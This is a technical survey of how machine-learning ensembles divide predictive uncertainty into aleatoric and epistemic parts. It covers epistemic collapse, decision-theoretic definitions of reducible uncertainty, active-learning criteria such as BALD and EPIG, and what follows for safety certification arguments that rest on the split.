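Suppose an ensemble is underconfident about common dog breeds and overconfident about rare ones. One constant can't correct both faults, because lowering confidence on rare breeds also lowers it on common ones. If the networks disagree more about rare breeds, a second constant can amplify their disagreement and so lower confidence mainly where it is too high. Joint calibration can therefore improve the final predictions even if neither part accurately estimates its source of uncertainty.

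The fit doesn't check how uncertainty is divided between the two parts, because it scores the ensemble by how much probability its averaged prediction gives to each held-out label, and different splits can produce the same average. The constants are also the same for every input, so they can only rescale existing disagreement. They can't help when every network makes the same uncertain prediction for the hairless cat.

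## Why ensemble disagreement can vanish while ignorance remains

The networks in an ensemble may agree because they have learned the answer, or because the same training led them all to the same unsupported prediction. In the second case, the epistemic estimate shrinks even though the ignorance it is meant to measure remains. Researchers call this epistemic collapse.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, varying the number of neurons and training images. They expected epistemic uncertainty to fall with more data and to rise with more neurons, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. On the digits, it fell with more data but also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low in large networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to peak. They called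 this region a "hole" and also found it with Monte Carlo dropout.

The estimates in the hole were also uninformative. With fewer than about a thousand training images, an ensemble of ten larger image-recognition networks was about as uncertain about the images it classified correctly as about those it misclassified, and adding training images raised its epistemic uncertainty. When Fellaji and Pennerath used the estimate to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, large networks with little data did worse than guessing. So did small networks with a lot of data, and Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain why.

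### Averaging inside a network

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes an explanation based on averaging. Suppose half of a large pool of networks give "cat" a probability of 90% and half give it 10%, so the mutual information is 0.53 bit. Suppose we then sort the networks into random groups, average the predictions within each group, and treat the groups as the members of the ensemble.

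| Networks per group | Average disagreement between groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 bit |
| 2 | 0.27 bit |
| 4 | 0.13 bit |
| 8 | 0.06 bit |

The networks disagree as much as before, but most of their disagreement is now within the groups, so comparing the groups doesn't measure it. Kirsch confirmed this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of up to twelve. As the groups grew, they disagreed less with each other about images of house numbers, and their disagreement became slightly less useful for distinguishing these from familiar images.

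Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network already contains an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. When Kirsch repeated the digit experiment with increasingly wide networks, disagreement fell on both digits and photographs of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. But the ensembles became slightly better at recognizing clothing as unfamiliar.

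Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement from a single wide network by searching for ten subsets of its weights that each still classified the digits well. The ten smaller networks disagreed nearly as much as an ensemble trained in the usual way. But the search favored subsets that differed from one another, so it may have created some of the disagreement. In pretrained vision networks, Kirsch removed the step that averages over regions of the image and treated the regions as an ensemble, with mixed results. The regions show different parts of a photograph, so their predictions could differ even in a network with no hidden disagreement. Kirsch acknowledges that the experiments fit the hypothesis but don't prove it.

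*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies a simpler kind of network, in which the hidden units are random and fixed and training adjusts only the last layer. It proves that if such networks have more hidden units than training examples, the average of infinitely many of them makes the same predictions as a single, infinitely wide network. The variance between members' predictions is therefore their average squared distance from the wide network's predictions. It measures how much predictions would change if the network were wider, not how much they would change with more data.

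In one special case, where the random units follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance at an input is

r² × S / (D − N − 1)

where D is the number of hidden units, N is the number of training examples and S depends on the fitted function. The factor r² is the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that puts a probability distribution directly on functions. With 100 training examples, going from 1,101 to 10,101 units divides the disagreement by ten if S stays the same, although r² has not changed. The ensemble still ranks inputs in the right order, but the size of its estimate depends on its width. This could explain how detection survives a collapse, since a detector needs only the ranking. The guarantee doesn't extend to more realistic units, however. With a standard type of unit, Dern and colleagues found that the ensemble and the Gaussian process were uncertain in noticeably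 different places.

### What a small ensemble cannot express

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that simple arithmetic also limits the epistemic estimate. Take two networks and two classes. If both networks are certain, either they agree and the total uncertainty is zero, or they contradict each other and it is log 2, or 0.693 nats, all of it epistemic. For any total in between, at least one network has to be unsure, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. The way to add the least is to keep one network certain of "cat" and let the other give "dog" a probability s. With h for the entropy of a two-way prediction,

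aleatoric = ½ h(s)

total = h(s/2)

In nats, with rounding, this gives:

| s | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.199 | 0.163 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.347 | 0.216 |
| 0.9 | 0.688 | 0.163 | 0.526 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

If two networks have a total uncertainty of 0.199 nats, at least 0.163 nats of it must be aleatoric. A large ensemble with the same total could have no aleatoric uncertainty if 95% of its members were certain of "cat" and 5% were certain of "dog", but two networks can't be split 95 to 5.

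With N networks, the same construction keeps all but one certain. The aleatoric uncertainty along the boundary is then h(s)/N, which is at most log(2)/N. This maximum is 0.347 nats for two networks, 0.139 for five and 0.069 for ten. All the forbidden combinations lie at or below it, but many other combinations in that range are possible. Christensen and colleagues prove that this is the true boundary for two classes and any number of networks. For more classes, they conjecture that the boundary still consists of cases with at most one unsure network, whose prediction is split between two classes. Their simulations support this conjecture, but it remains unproven.

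For two classes, the boundary gives the largest share of the total that can be epistemic:

| Average prediction for "cat" | 2 networks | 5 networks | 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18% | 43% | 65% |
| 99% | 12% | 29% | 42% |
| 99.9% | 9% | 20% | 29% |

Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, so this cap gets tighter as they grow. Christensen and colleagues trained networks with between 4 and 41 million weights on digits and CIFAR-10, leaving three classes out of each dataset. Both uncertainty estimates shrank as the networks grew, and the epistemic share fell to about 20% in the largest ones. Yet accuracy and detection of the missing classes both improved. A falling epistemic share therefore isn't by itself evidence that an ensemble has become worse at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. In these experiments, the aleatoric estimate often detected the missing classes better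 than the epistemic estimate did.

The cap doesn't explain why networks become confident, or why their disagreement might fall well below it. Christensen and colleagues present the cap as one of several contributors to collapse.

### Collapse beneath a known truth

Nobody knew the true epistemic uncertainty in the image experiments, so some of the low estimates may have been correct. Young avoided this problem with an artificial task in which the probability of one label is either 90% or 10%, depending on a hidden coin flip that can't be inferred from the training data. The correct belief gives the two possibilities equal weight, like the pool of networks in Kirsch's case, and its epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits (0.368 nats).

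On this task, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks. Early in training their mutual information was 0.231 nats, which reflected only their random starting weights. By the end it was 0.00035 nats, while the true value was still 0.368. The best single prediction without knowing the flip is 50%, and the logarithmic loss pushes each network toward it. Once all the networks predict 50%, they no longer disagree. The entropy formula then classifies almost all of the 0.693 nats of total uncertainty as aleatoric, although more than half of it is epistemic.

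Young proves that ensemble disagreement vanishes whenever a single predictor minimizes the expected loss and longer training brings every network to it. Adding members doesn't restore the disagreement. The averaged prediction is also correct, so checking only its calibration won't reveal the problem.

The theorem applies most directly to networks that learn to make predictions from a new dataset by training on many simulated problems, including the answers to their test questions. An ordinary ensemble trains on one dataset, which does not determine its predictions for unfamiliar inputs.

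Young's second theorem addresses this case. Consider a linear model with two weights, whose prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and one training example with x = (1, 0) and y = 3. Training sets w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at its random starting value. For the input (0, 1) the prediction is w₂, so if the starting weights have standard deviation α, the ensemble's variance is α². Making the starting weights ten times as large therefore multiplies the measured epistemic uncertainty by a hundred, even though the data are the same.

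A Bayesian who believed before training that the weights had standard deviation τ would report τ² instead. Young shows that for any linear model with more weights than examples, trained on noise-free data, the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the Bayesian variance. In a simulation with 60 weights and 20 examples, the formula predicted the variance of 256-model ensembles with a median error of 1.9%.

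Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure, not the epistemic uncertainty. This is right about the size of the estimate but too strong about how it ranks inputs. In the linear model, both variances are highest for the inputs least like the training examples, and only the scale is arbitrary. But real training can destroy even the ranking. Many engineers add a penalty on large weights, which in the two-weight model would pull w₂ to zero in every network. The networks would then all make the same prediction for the input (0, 1) without having learned anything about it.

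### How far this covers ordinary ensembles

Young describes practical ensembles as falling between the two theorems, because engineers stop training early and tune the starting weights. That is plausible, but neither theorem predicts how much the members of a particular ensemble should disagree, so experiments on ordinary ensembles are needed.

In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained ensembles of five graph neural networks, which repeatedly pass information between neighbouring points, on eight datasets of connected points, such as roads and molecules. The epistemic part was small on every dataset, and using ten networks changed little. For classification, the ensembles gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability than single networks, compared with a gain of about 20% in earlier work on image recognition.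 The networks seemed to have learned much the same function with different weights, because averaging their weights into one network generally made it perform worse.

Vieira and colleagues attribute this agreement to smoothing. All members fit the training labels, so they agree at the training points. Passing information between neighbours makes each network's predictions change gradually, so the members can differ only a little at the points in between. They prove an upper bound on the total disagreement that depends on how smooth the predictions are and how well the other points connect to the training points. The argument relies on this smoothing, so it doesn't apply to all networks.

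The clearest failure came in predicting traffic speeds on a road network. The ensemble's average log loss was 2.39, far worse than the 1.37 from a baseline that predicted the same average speed and spread for every road. The ensemble's average predictions were more accurate than the baseline's, so the problem was overconfidence. Collapse was not the only cause, because each network also underestimated the noise, and combining them barely corrected this.

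Networks can also agree because they share an error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly in one region where the data have almost no noise. The networks all smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, so the epistemic estimate stayed low and the aleatoric estimate absorbed the error. Jiménez and colleagues argue that an ensemble trained on one dataset captures only the effects of random training choices, and misses both shared error and the variation that a different sample of data would have caused.

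Experiments in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) suggest that the second omission matters less than it sounds, because random training choices caused more variation than data sampling did. This is a reasonable defence of using ensembles to estimate how much predictions vary, but it doesn't address errors that all members share, since those cause no variation.

### Uncertain weights and a known function

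The reverse can also happen. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows that a network's weights can remain uncertain after the data have settled every prediction. Suppose the true function is max(0, x), which a single neuron can compute with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1. A network with two neurons can divide the work, using weights of √c for the first neuron and √(1 − c) for the second:

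c · max(0, x) + (1 − c) · max(0, x) = max(0, x)

Any c between 0 and 1 gives the same function. The sum of the squared weights is always 2, so a penalty on large weights is the same for every division. Even unlimited data would leave c unknown. Rügamer derives the resulting distribution of weights for networks with one hidden layer, and simulations with up to 40 hidden neurons and about 16,000 examples matched it closely.

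This uncertainty is harmless for prediction. It doesn't affect mutual information or the variance of the predictions, and Rügamer notes that working with functions instead of weights largely avoids the problem. This uncertainty does matter for methods that use the weights directly, such as those that protect important weights while a network learns a new task.

It also weakens Fellaji and Pennerath's expectation that epistemic uncertainty should rise with network size. Extra neurons always create more ways to write the same function, but they need not create more functions that fit the data, so epistemic uncertainty can even fall modestly as networks grow. The low estimates for large networks trained on few images are harder to justify, because those networks clearly had much left to learn.

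### What might restore the disagreement

The simplest remedy is to use more networks, which shrinks the forbidden region and reduces a bias that Christensen and colleagues describe, in which small ensembles underestimate mutual information on average. If half of all networks would predict 90% and half 10%, two random networks will give the same prediction half the time, so the average estimate is 0.27 bit instead of 0.53. With five networks it is 0.43 bit. Christensen and colleagues reduce the bias without training more networks, by leaving out each member in turn and extrapolating from the change to a larger ensemble. With this correction, the average epistemic estimate on their data stayed mostly flat as members were added. But neither method can recover disagreement that training has removed from the whole population of networks, as in Young's experiment.

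Another approach is to build in disagreement that only training data can remove. Young cites the randomized priors of Osband and colleagues (2018), which give each network a fixed random function that training can't change. The trainable part learns to cancel this function where there are data, and elsewhere the random functions keep the networks' predictions different. In the linear model, this amounts to setting α equal to τ. The engineer still has to choose the scale, as with any Bayesian prior, but now does so deliberately. The method wouldn't prevent the collapse in Young's first theorem, where the networks receive labels for the test question and so would learn to cancel the random functions there too.

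In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) attribute the unexpected behaviour to poor approximation of the posterior, not to mutual information itself. They add a "conflictual loss" to the training of ensembles and report that the epistemic estimate then behaves as they require, without reducing accuracy or calibration. However, an estimate that follows the expected trend can still give the wrong amount of uncertainty, and the trend itself may be open to question.

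Distance and density scores, such as the Mahalanobis score, don't depend on disagreement. On the road network, Vieira and colleagues' best method was a Gaussian process whose uncertainty grew with distance from the measured roads. Its log loss was 0.98, against 2.39 for the ensemble. The task suited the Gaussian process because traffic speeds vary smoothly along roads and there were no other useful features to learn from. A Bayesian version of the graph network scored 1.32, so graph networks can do better than their ensembles.

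Distances between places are clear on a road map, but a network has to learn its own measure of similarity for photographs. That measure fails if the network represents new classes like familiar ones, as de Jong and colleagues suspected. Distance also can't reveal errors on familiar inputs. The networks that smoothed over the oscillating curve would still have looked trustworthy by this measure if there were enough training points nearby.

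## Which data would reduce the uncertainty

An engineer with a perfect estimate of a model's epistemic uncertainty would still have to decide what data to collect. Defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data removes doesn't settle that choice, because some data may remove much of it and other data none. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers should replace the aleatoric–epistemic view with one that starts from the decision that depends on the prediction. Young keeps the word "epistemic" but proves that its usual definition contradicts its usual measure. On both accounts, how much uncertainty can be reduced depends on where the new data will come from.

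### Uncertainty as expected loss

Bickford Smith and colleagues imagine someone who has to choose an action a before knowing an outcome z, with a loss ℓ(a, z) that measures how bad each combination would be. This person picks the action with the lowest expected loss under their current beliefs p. Their uncertainty is the loss they still expect from that best action:

h(p) = minimum over a of the average of ℓ(a, z) under p

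Suppose a dispatcher thinks a delivery is equally likely to take 40 or 60 minutes and has to quote a single time. If the loss is the squared error, quoting 40 has an expected loss of ½ × 0² + ½ × 20², or 200. Quoting 50 has an expected loss of 100, which is the lowest possible. The best quote is always the mean, and its expected loss is the variance, so the variance measures the dispatcher's uncertainty under this loss.

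Now suppose the dispatcher reports a probability for each of the two times and incurs a loss of −log₂ p, where p is the probability they gave to the time that occurs. They minimize their expected loss by honestly reporting 50% for each. That expected loss is 1 bit, which is the entropy.

Measures based on proper scoring rules use the same idea, but here the action does not have to be a prediction. If the dispatcher only has to decide whether the van will be back within two hours, they have no uncertainty by this measure, although the delivery time is as unpredictable as before.

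The reducible part of the uncertainty is the expected fall in this loss. Write pₙ for the beliefs after n observations, and π for a policy for collecting more. The expected fall from m further observations is

h(pₙ) − average of h(pₙ₊ₘ)

where the average runs over the data that π would actually produce. As m grows without limit, the difference becomes the reducible uncertainty, and the average that remains is the irreducible uncertainty.

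The split therefore depends on the loss, the learning method that turns data into beliefs, and the data-collection policy. Any learning method can be used, including a single network with fixed weights. The entropy formula, by contrast, requires a distribution over parameters and assumes exact Bayesian updating.

The straight line fitted to a noiseless parabola shows why the policy matters. With unlimited data spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best line is flat and its errors have a variance of 0.089. With unlimited data from 0 to 1 only, the best line is y = x − 1/6 and the variance is 0.0056. An engineer predicting y at x = 0.5 who treats these errors as constant noise would therefore find 16 times as much irreducible uncertainty under the first policy as under the second. According to Bickford Smith and colleagues, the policy stops mattering only under strict conditions, such as a model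 class that contains the truth, exact Bayesian updating and samples that cover all inputs densely.

Nobody has unlimited data, so they recommend estimating the reduction in uncertainty from a limited number m of new observations. This still requires simulating those observations with the current model, and usually approximating how the model would learn from them. Both approximations are likely to get worse as m grows.

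### What the standard formula estimates

Bickford Smith and colleagues object that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each for several different quantities. An example with a fair coin shows how these quantities differ. Suppose a learner starts with a flat belief about the coin's bias and sees one toss land heads. The learner now predicts heads with a probability of two thirds, a prediction with an entropy of 0.92 bits. Suppose also that someone will test the prediction on a different coin, which lands heads 90% of the time.

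| Quantity | Usual name | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each toss in the training data | Aleatoric | 1 |
| Entropy of each toss in the test data | Aleatoric | 0.47 |
| Entropy of the prediction after unlimited training tosses | Aleatoric | 1 |
| Average entropy in the standard formula | Aleatoric | 0.72 |
| Entropy of the belief about the bias | Epistemic | −0.28 |
| Fall in the prediction's entropy after unlimited training tosses | Epistemic | −0.08 |
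| Mutual information | Epistemic | 0.20 |

(The entropy of a belief about a continuous quantity can be negative.)

The formula's 0.72 bit is an estimate of the entropy that will remain in the long run, whose true value is 1 bit. If the learner's beliefs are right on average, no other estimate has a lower expected squared error. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues derive the standard formula in the same way. A different measure of error would give a different best estimate. Absolute error, for example, would replace the average with a median. Even the best estimate may be inaccurate for a particular coin.

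Bickford Smith and colleagues compared the mutual information with the actual long-run fall in the prediction's entropy, and with the information about the parameters that one more real observation would provide on average. They used two problems simple enough for exact Bayesian updating, a fair coin and a normal distribution whose mean and variance the learner didn't know. They gave the learner 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations and averaged the squared errors over 50 runs. Both errors shrank as the data grew, but the mutual information was closer to the information gain from one more observation.

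The table works through some typical results for the coin, again starting from a flat belief and in bits.

| Heads so far | Mutual information | Actual expected gain from one more toss | Actual long-run fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.197 | 0.123 | −0.082 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.057 | 0.041 | −0.082 |
| 55 of 100 | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.007 |
| 510 of 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | −0.0003 |

In every row, the formula predicts that the entropy will fall, but it will rise as the learner's estimate approaches that of a fair coin. The formula's prediction of the benefit of the next toss is also wrong, but much closer. Both errors arise because the learner simulates future tosses with a biased coin.

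Bickford Smith and colleagues see the same problem in published experiments on images, including those of Wimmer and colleagues. With little training data, assuming that all the entropy was reducible would have been more accurate than using the mutual information. They also suggest that aleatoric and epistemic estimates are entangled partly because both are estimated inaccurately from limited data.

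### Why BALD still picks useful labels

BALD, which uses mutual information to choose the data to label, has worked well in practice. This is puzzling if mutual information is a poor estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. In experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues reanalysed, the entropy of the prediction was a better estimate of that reduction, yet choosing data with BALD produced more accurate models.

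Their explanation is that active learning requests only one label or a small batch at a time, so the choice depends on how much the model would learn from the next label rather than from unlimited data. BALD estimates the former fairly well. They offer this as a plausible reading of their results and don't claim that it holds everywhere.

BALD measures information about the model's parameters, but some parameters may not affect the predictions that matter. An alternative, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures how much a label would reduce uncertainty about those predictions.

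Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, derive a rule for choosing which data to label from the user's chosen loss. The calculation is practical for losses whose best action is a mean or a weighted mean, including squared error and logarithmic loss. In one test, a program learned a wavy curve with two tall peaks, starting from three labelled points and choosing 25 more. The researchers scored it by squared error and by a weighted version in which errors count more where the curve is high.

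| How the program chose points | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| To reduce squared error | 0.34 | 107 |
| To reduce weighted squared error | 1.59 | 72 |

Each rule did best on its own loss. The rule for the weighted loss did worse than random choice on ordinary squared error, because it chose points mostly around the peaks. So which data are most useful depends on what the predictions are for, even when the model and the available data are the same. Huang and colleagues found similar advantages on several small real datasets. They used Gaussian processes and random forests, so the results don't show how well the method would work with deep networks.

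### A device with two buttons

Young's counterexample, published in June 2026, amounts to a device with two buttons. The red button lights a lamp half the time, at random. The blue button either always lights it or never does, depending on a hidden switch whose two positions are equally likely. A learner has watched someone press the red button many times, but nobody has pressed the blue one. The learner must predict whether the blue button will light the lamp.

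The learner should say 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit (log 2, or 0.693 nats, in Young's notation). Anyone who knew the position of the switch would have no uncertainty, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. Pressing the red button has the same chance of lighting the lamp whichever way the switch is set, so even a million presses provide no information about the switch, and the mutual information stays at 1 bit. A single press of the blue button reduces the mutual information to zero.

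Young uses this example to test two statements that researchers commonly combine:

- Epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

All of this uncertainty is epistemic if the term means the mutual information, but none of it is if the term means the part that vanishes with more training data and those data are all red presses. No classification can therefore satisfy both definitions. Calling the uncertainty aleatoric doesn't resolve the conflict, since the formula gives an aleatoric value of zero and one press of the right button would remove the uncertainty.

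Young resolves the contradiction by making reducibility relative to an acquisition class, the set of ways in which someone may collect further data. The irreducible epistemic uncertainty for a given class is the lowest average mutual information that any plan in the class can reach. It is 1 bit if the class contains only red presses and zero if it contains a blue press. This leads to a three-way division:

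| Kind of uncertainty | What would remove it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, even if someone revealed every hidden fact in the model | Whether the next red press will light the lamp |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | How often the red button lights the lamp, for a learner who doesn't know |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Only data from a different source | Whether the blue button works |

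Mechanism-reducible uncertainty overlaps with the distributional uncertainty that prior networks are designed to detect, but it is defined by which data would remove it rather than by how unusual the input looks.

The decision-theoretic account avoids a contradiction on the device because it already takes the data-collection policy as an input. With the loss, learner and beliefs held fixed, the reducible uncertainty is zero if the policy is to press red and 1 bit if it is to press blue. Young adds to this account, and to the similar view of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, by proving that leaving the source of the data unstated can lead to contradictory answers, not just vague ones.

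### What an observation is worth

Young also derives an exact formula for how much an observation Z reduces epistemic uncertainty about an outcome Y. Write J for the hidden facts, and I for mutual information given the data so far. On average,

fall in epistemic uncertainty = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

The first term is how much one learns about the hidden facts from Z, and the subtracted term is how much one would still learn about them from Z after already knowing Y.

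Suppose the device also has a green button with its own hidden switch, which is independent of the blue button's switch. J is now the positions of both switches, and Y is whether the next blue press lights the lamp. The values below are in bits.

| Button pressed | Information about the switches | Information left once Y is known | Fall in uncertainty about Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
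| Green | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 1 |

BALD would score the green and blue buttons equally, because each reveals the position of one switch. Only the blue button helps with the prediction, and both Young's formula and EPIG would give it the higher score. Whenever the hidden facts account for every connection between Z and Y, as they do here, Young's formula reduces to the mutual information between Z and Y, which EPIG measures.

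If Z and Y are still dependent when J is known, observing Z can increase epistemic uncertainty. Young's simplest example has a hidden bit J, an unrelated random bit Y to be predicted, and a sensor that shows only whether the two match.

| | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the sensor | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| After reading the sensor | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Knowing J would not have helped to predict Y before the reading, but it would now reveal Y completely. The reading has turned all the aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without changing the total.

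More data of a familiar kind can have the same effect. In Young's experiment, a Bayesian learner sees noisy points from a smooth random curve for x between −3 and 3 and predicts the value at x = 4. Its two hypotheses are identical inside the training range, but under one of them the curve swings more widely outside it. As the number of training points rose from 2 to 32, the epistemic term increased about 25%, from 0.01154 to 0.01446 nats. The average over ten repeats, each with 2,000 simulated datasets, rose at every step.

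The increase makes sense because more points near the edge of the training range show more precisely where the curve is heading. Each hypothesis then gives a more specific prediction at x = 4, so the two predictions are easier to tell apart. At x = 8, which is too far from the training points for them to constrain the curve much, the term stayed at 0.1155 nats.

This result depends on how the experiment defines the epistemic term, which covers only uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. Uncertainty about the shape of the curve under either hypothesis counts as aleatoric, although more points reduce it. The total uncertainty at x = 4 falls on average, as it must for an exact Bayesian learner with a correct model. If J included the whole curve, additional points could not raise the epistemic term on average either. Young concludes that spending on familiar data in such cases is "worth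 at most zero". That is true for the epistemic term, but the extra points still improve the prediction.

Young turns the result into a statistical test. If familiar data reveal nothing about J, the epistemic term can't fall on average as they accumulate, so a significant fall shows that they do reveal something. The test gave the right answer in all twenty trials, though familiar data could distinguish the hypotheses in only half of them. But the test requires an accurate value for the epistemic term, which Young could calculate because the hypotheses were known. Engineers usually have only the disagreement among an ensemble's models, which can vanish while epistemic uncertainty remains. A flat curve also doesn't prove that familiar data are useless, because the uncertainty may be falling slowly.

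### Does anyone mean "reducible" so literally?

Young considers the objection that nobody believes more of the same data will remove all epistemic uncertainty. Most practitioners would say they mean that some data could remove it in principle. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use almost these words in their survey, and their Swahili example fits Young's third category well, since reading more English wouldn't reveal what "kichwa" means. They also ask what "reducible" means, and note that the obvious answer, observing more training data while the rest of the problem stays fixed, doesn't cover every case.

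Young replies that "some data" is itself an acquisition class, so anyone who raises the objection has accepted the main point. If the class has no limits, the definition becomes equivalent to the measure. Young also argues that researchers still build methods on the literal belief, even if few would defend it in print. Two practices mentioned in the first section rely on it: collecting more data where epistemic uncertainty is high, and validating estimators by checking that their estimates fall as the dataset grows. According to Young, Amini and colleagues' evidential regression builds this decline into its formula.

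The point about validation is the strongest. On the two-button device, a test that requires the estimate to fall as data are added would reject an estimator that correctly reported 1 bit after a million red presses and accept one that wrongly fell to zero. Kendall and Gal's estimate for indoor pictures did not fall when they added street scenes, and by the same argument that was not necessarily a fault.

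The complaint about data collection applies to fewer systems. An active-learning program that can request a label for any input will press the blue button first, because BALD scores it at 1 bit and the red button at zero. The budget is wasted only if the available examples include no blue presses, or if engineers respond to the warning by ordering more ordinary data.

*JUCAL* suggests, more carefully, that epistemic uncertainty could be defined as what more training observations reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty as what measuring more features reduces. It avoids the phrase "more data", which could mean either, and doesn't call aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible". It adds that people must first agree on what an observation is. If a hospital measures each patient repeatedly, more frequent measurements would reduce aleatoric uncertainty when an observation is a patient's whole record, but epistemic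 uncertainty when it is a single measurement.

They support the proposal with experiments on six text-classification datasets. When they added training texts, the epistemic estimate fell significantly on all six datasets for ensembles of 50 networks, and on five of the six for ensembles of five networks. The aleatoric estimate rose on some datasets and fell on others. They describe these estimates as noisy and call for more experiments.

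This definition removes one ambiguity but doesn't escape Young's counterexample, because a red press and a blue press each count as one training observation. Adding the source of the observations to the definition would fix this. The change would be small, since *JUCAL* already notes that observations from one region of the input space mainly reduce uncertainty in that region.

### When the other kind of data is rare

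The contradiction is exact only if the training data contain no blue presses at all. Suppose instead that a fraction η of the presses are blue. A single one settles the question, so the expected epistemic uncertainty after n presses is the chance that none of them was blue:

(1 − η)ⁿ bits

| Share of blue presses | After 100 presses | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.37 bit | 0.00004 bit | Practically 0 |
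| 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 bit | 0.37 bit | 0.00005 bit |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 bit | 0.90 bit | 0.37 bit |

For any share of blue presses η above zero, the uncertainty eventually vanishes, and the definition and the measure agree again. But the data needed grows as 1/η, so if blue presses are ten times as rare, the learner needs ten times as many presses. A team with 1,000 examples could hardly tell a share of 1 in 10,000 from a share of zero by watching the uncertainty fall.

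Young proves a similar result for a noisier device, on which the blue button lights the lamp either 90% or 10% of the time. The epistemic uncertainty then starts at 0.53 bit, and at least a quarter of it remains until the number of presses exceeds about 0.78/η. If one press in 10,000 is blue, that is about 7,800 presses. Pressing the blue button once on purpose would reduce the uncertainty to 0.21 bit on average, and pressing it twice to 0.12 bit.

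An engineer can use these figures to compare costs. If one ordinary example in 10,000 is of the kind that matters, finding one takes 10,000 ordinary examples on average. Collecting such an example deliberately is therefore worth it even if it costs thousands of times as much as an ordinary one, unless the ordinary examples are useful for something else. The engineer can only make this comparison for kinds of input that somebody has thought of.

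## What follows for safety arguments that rest on the split

Safety engineers already use the aleatoric–epistemic split when they discuss whether machine-learning systems are safe enough. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) reviews 217 papers on certification, with an emphasis on transport. It describes epistemic uncertainty as "assumed to be reducible as more and more data is available" and aleatoric uncertainty as "irreducible". It counts uncertainty analysis as part of certification because the analysis concerns "the ability of a model to detect unknown situations".

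Similar wording appears elsewhere. In a study of emergency-vehicle detection, Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, reason that if a model's epistemic uncertainty is high, its training data probably do "not fully encompass the input domain". Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write that inputs outside the training distribution lead to high epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks. A recent review, *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026), still calls epistemic uncertainty reducible "unlike aleatory uncertainty". None of these authors states all three of the following inferences outright, but an assessor could easily draw them from this wording:

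- Epistemic uncertainty is low, so the training data suffice.
- The rest is aleatoric, so nobody can reduce it and the assessor may accept it.
- A runtime epistemic score will catch unfamiliar inputs.

Other authors are more careful. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), Gansch and Adee describe aleatory uncertainty as "irreducible for a given choice of a probabilistic model", which leaves open whether another model could reduce it. Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling, a systems-modelling standard from the Object Management Group, treats reducibility as a separate question. Zhang, Li and Yue explain in *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026) that engineers record in one field whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic, and in another whether it is fully reducible, partially reducible or irreducible. Their example is a cruise-control system whose radar may be blocked.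 They label the uncertainty about whether the controller will receive its signal as epistemic but only partially reducible.

The split also appears in work on safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and testing them against objections. They sort systems by how far anyone can observe and test them:

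| The system | How assessors can check the safety argument |
|---|---|
| Exists and is directly testable | Against the system itself |
| Exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively | Partly against the system, with extrapolation for the rest |
| Does not exist yet, but is of a known kind | Against earlier systems, tested components and established theory |
| Is unprecedented | Only by the quality of the reasoning |

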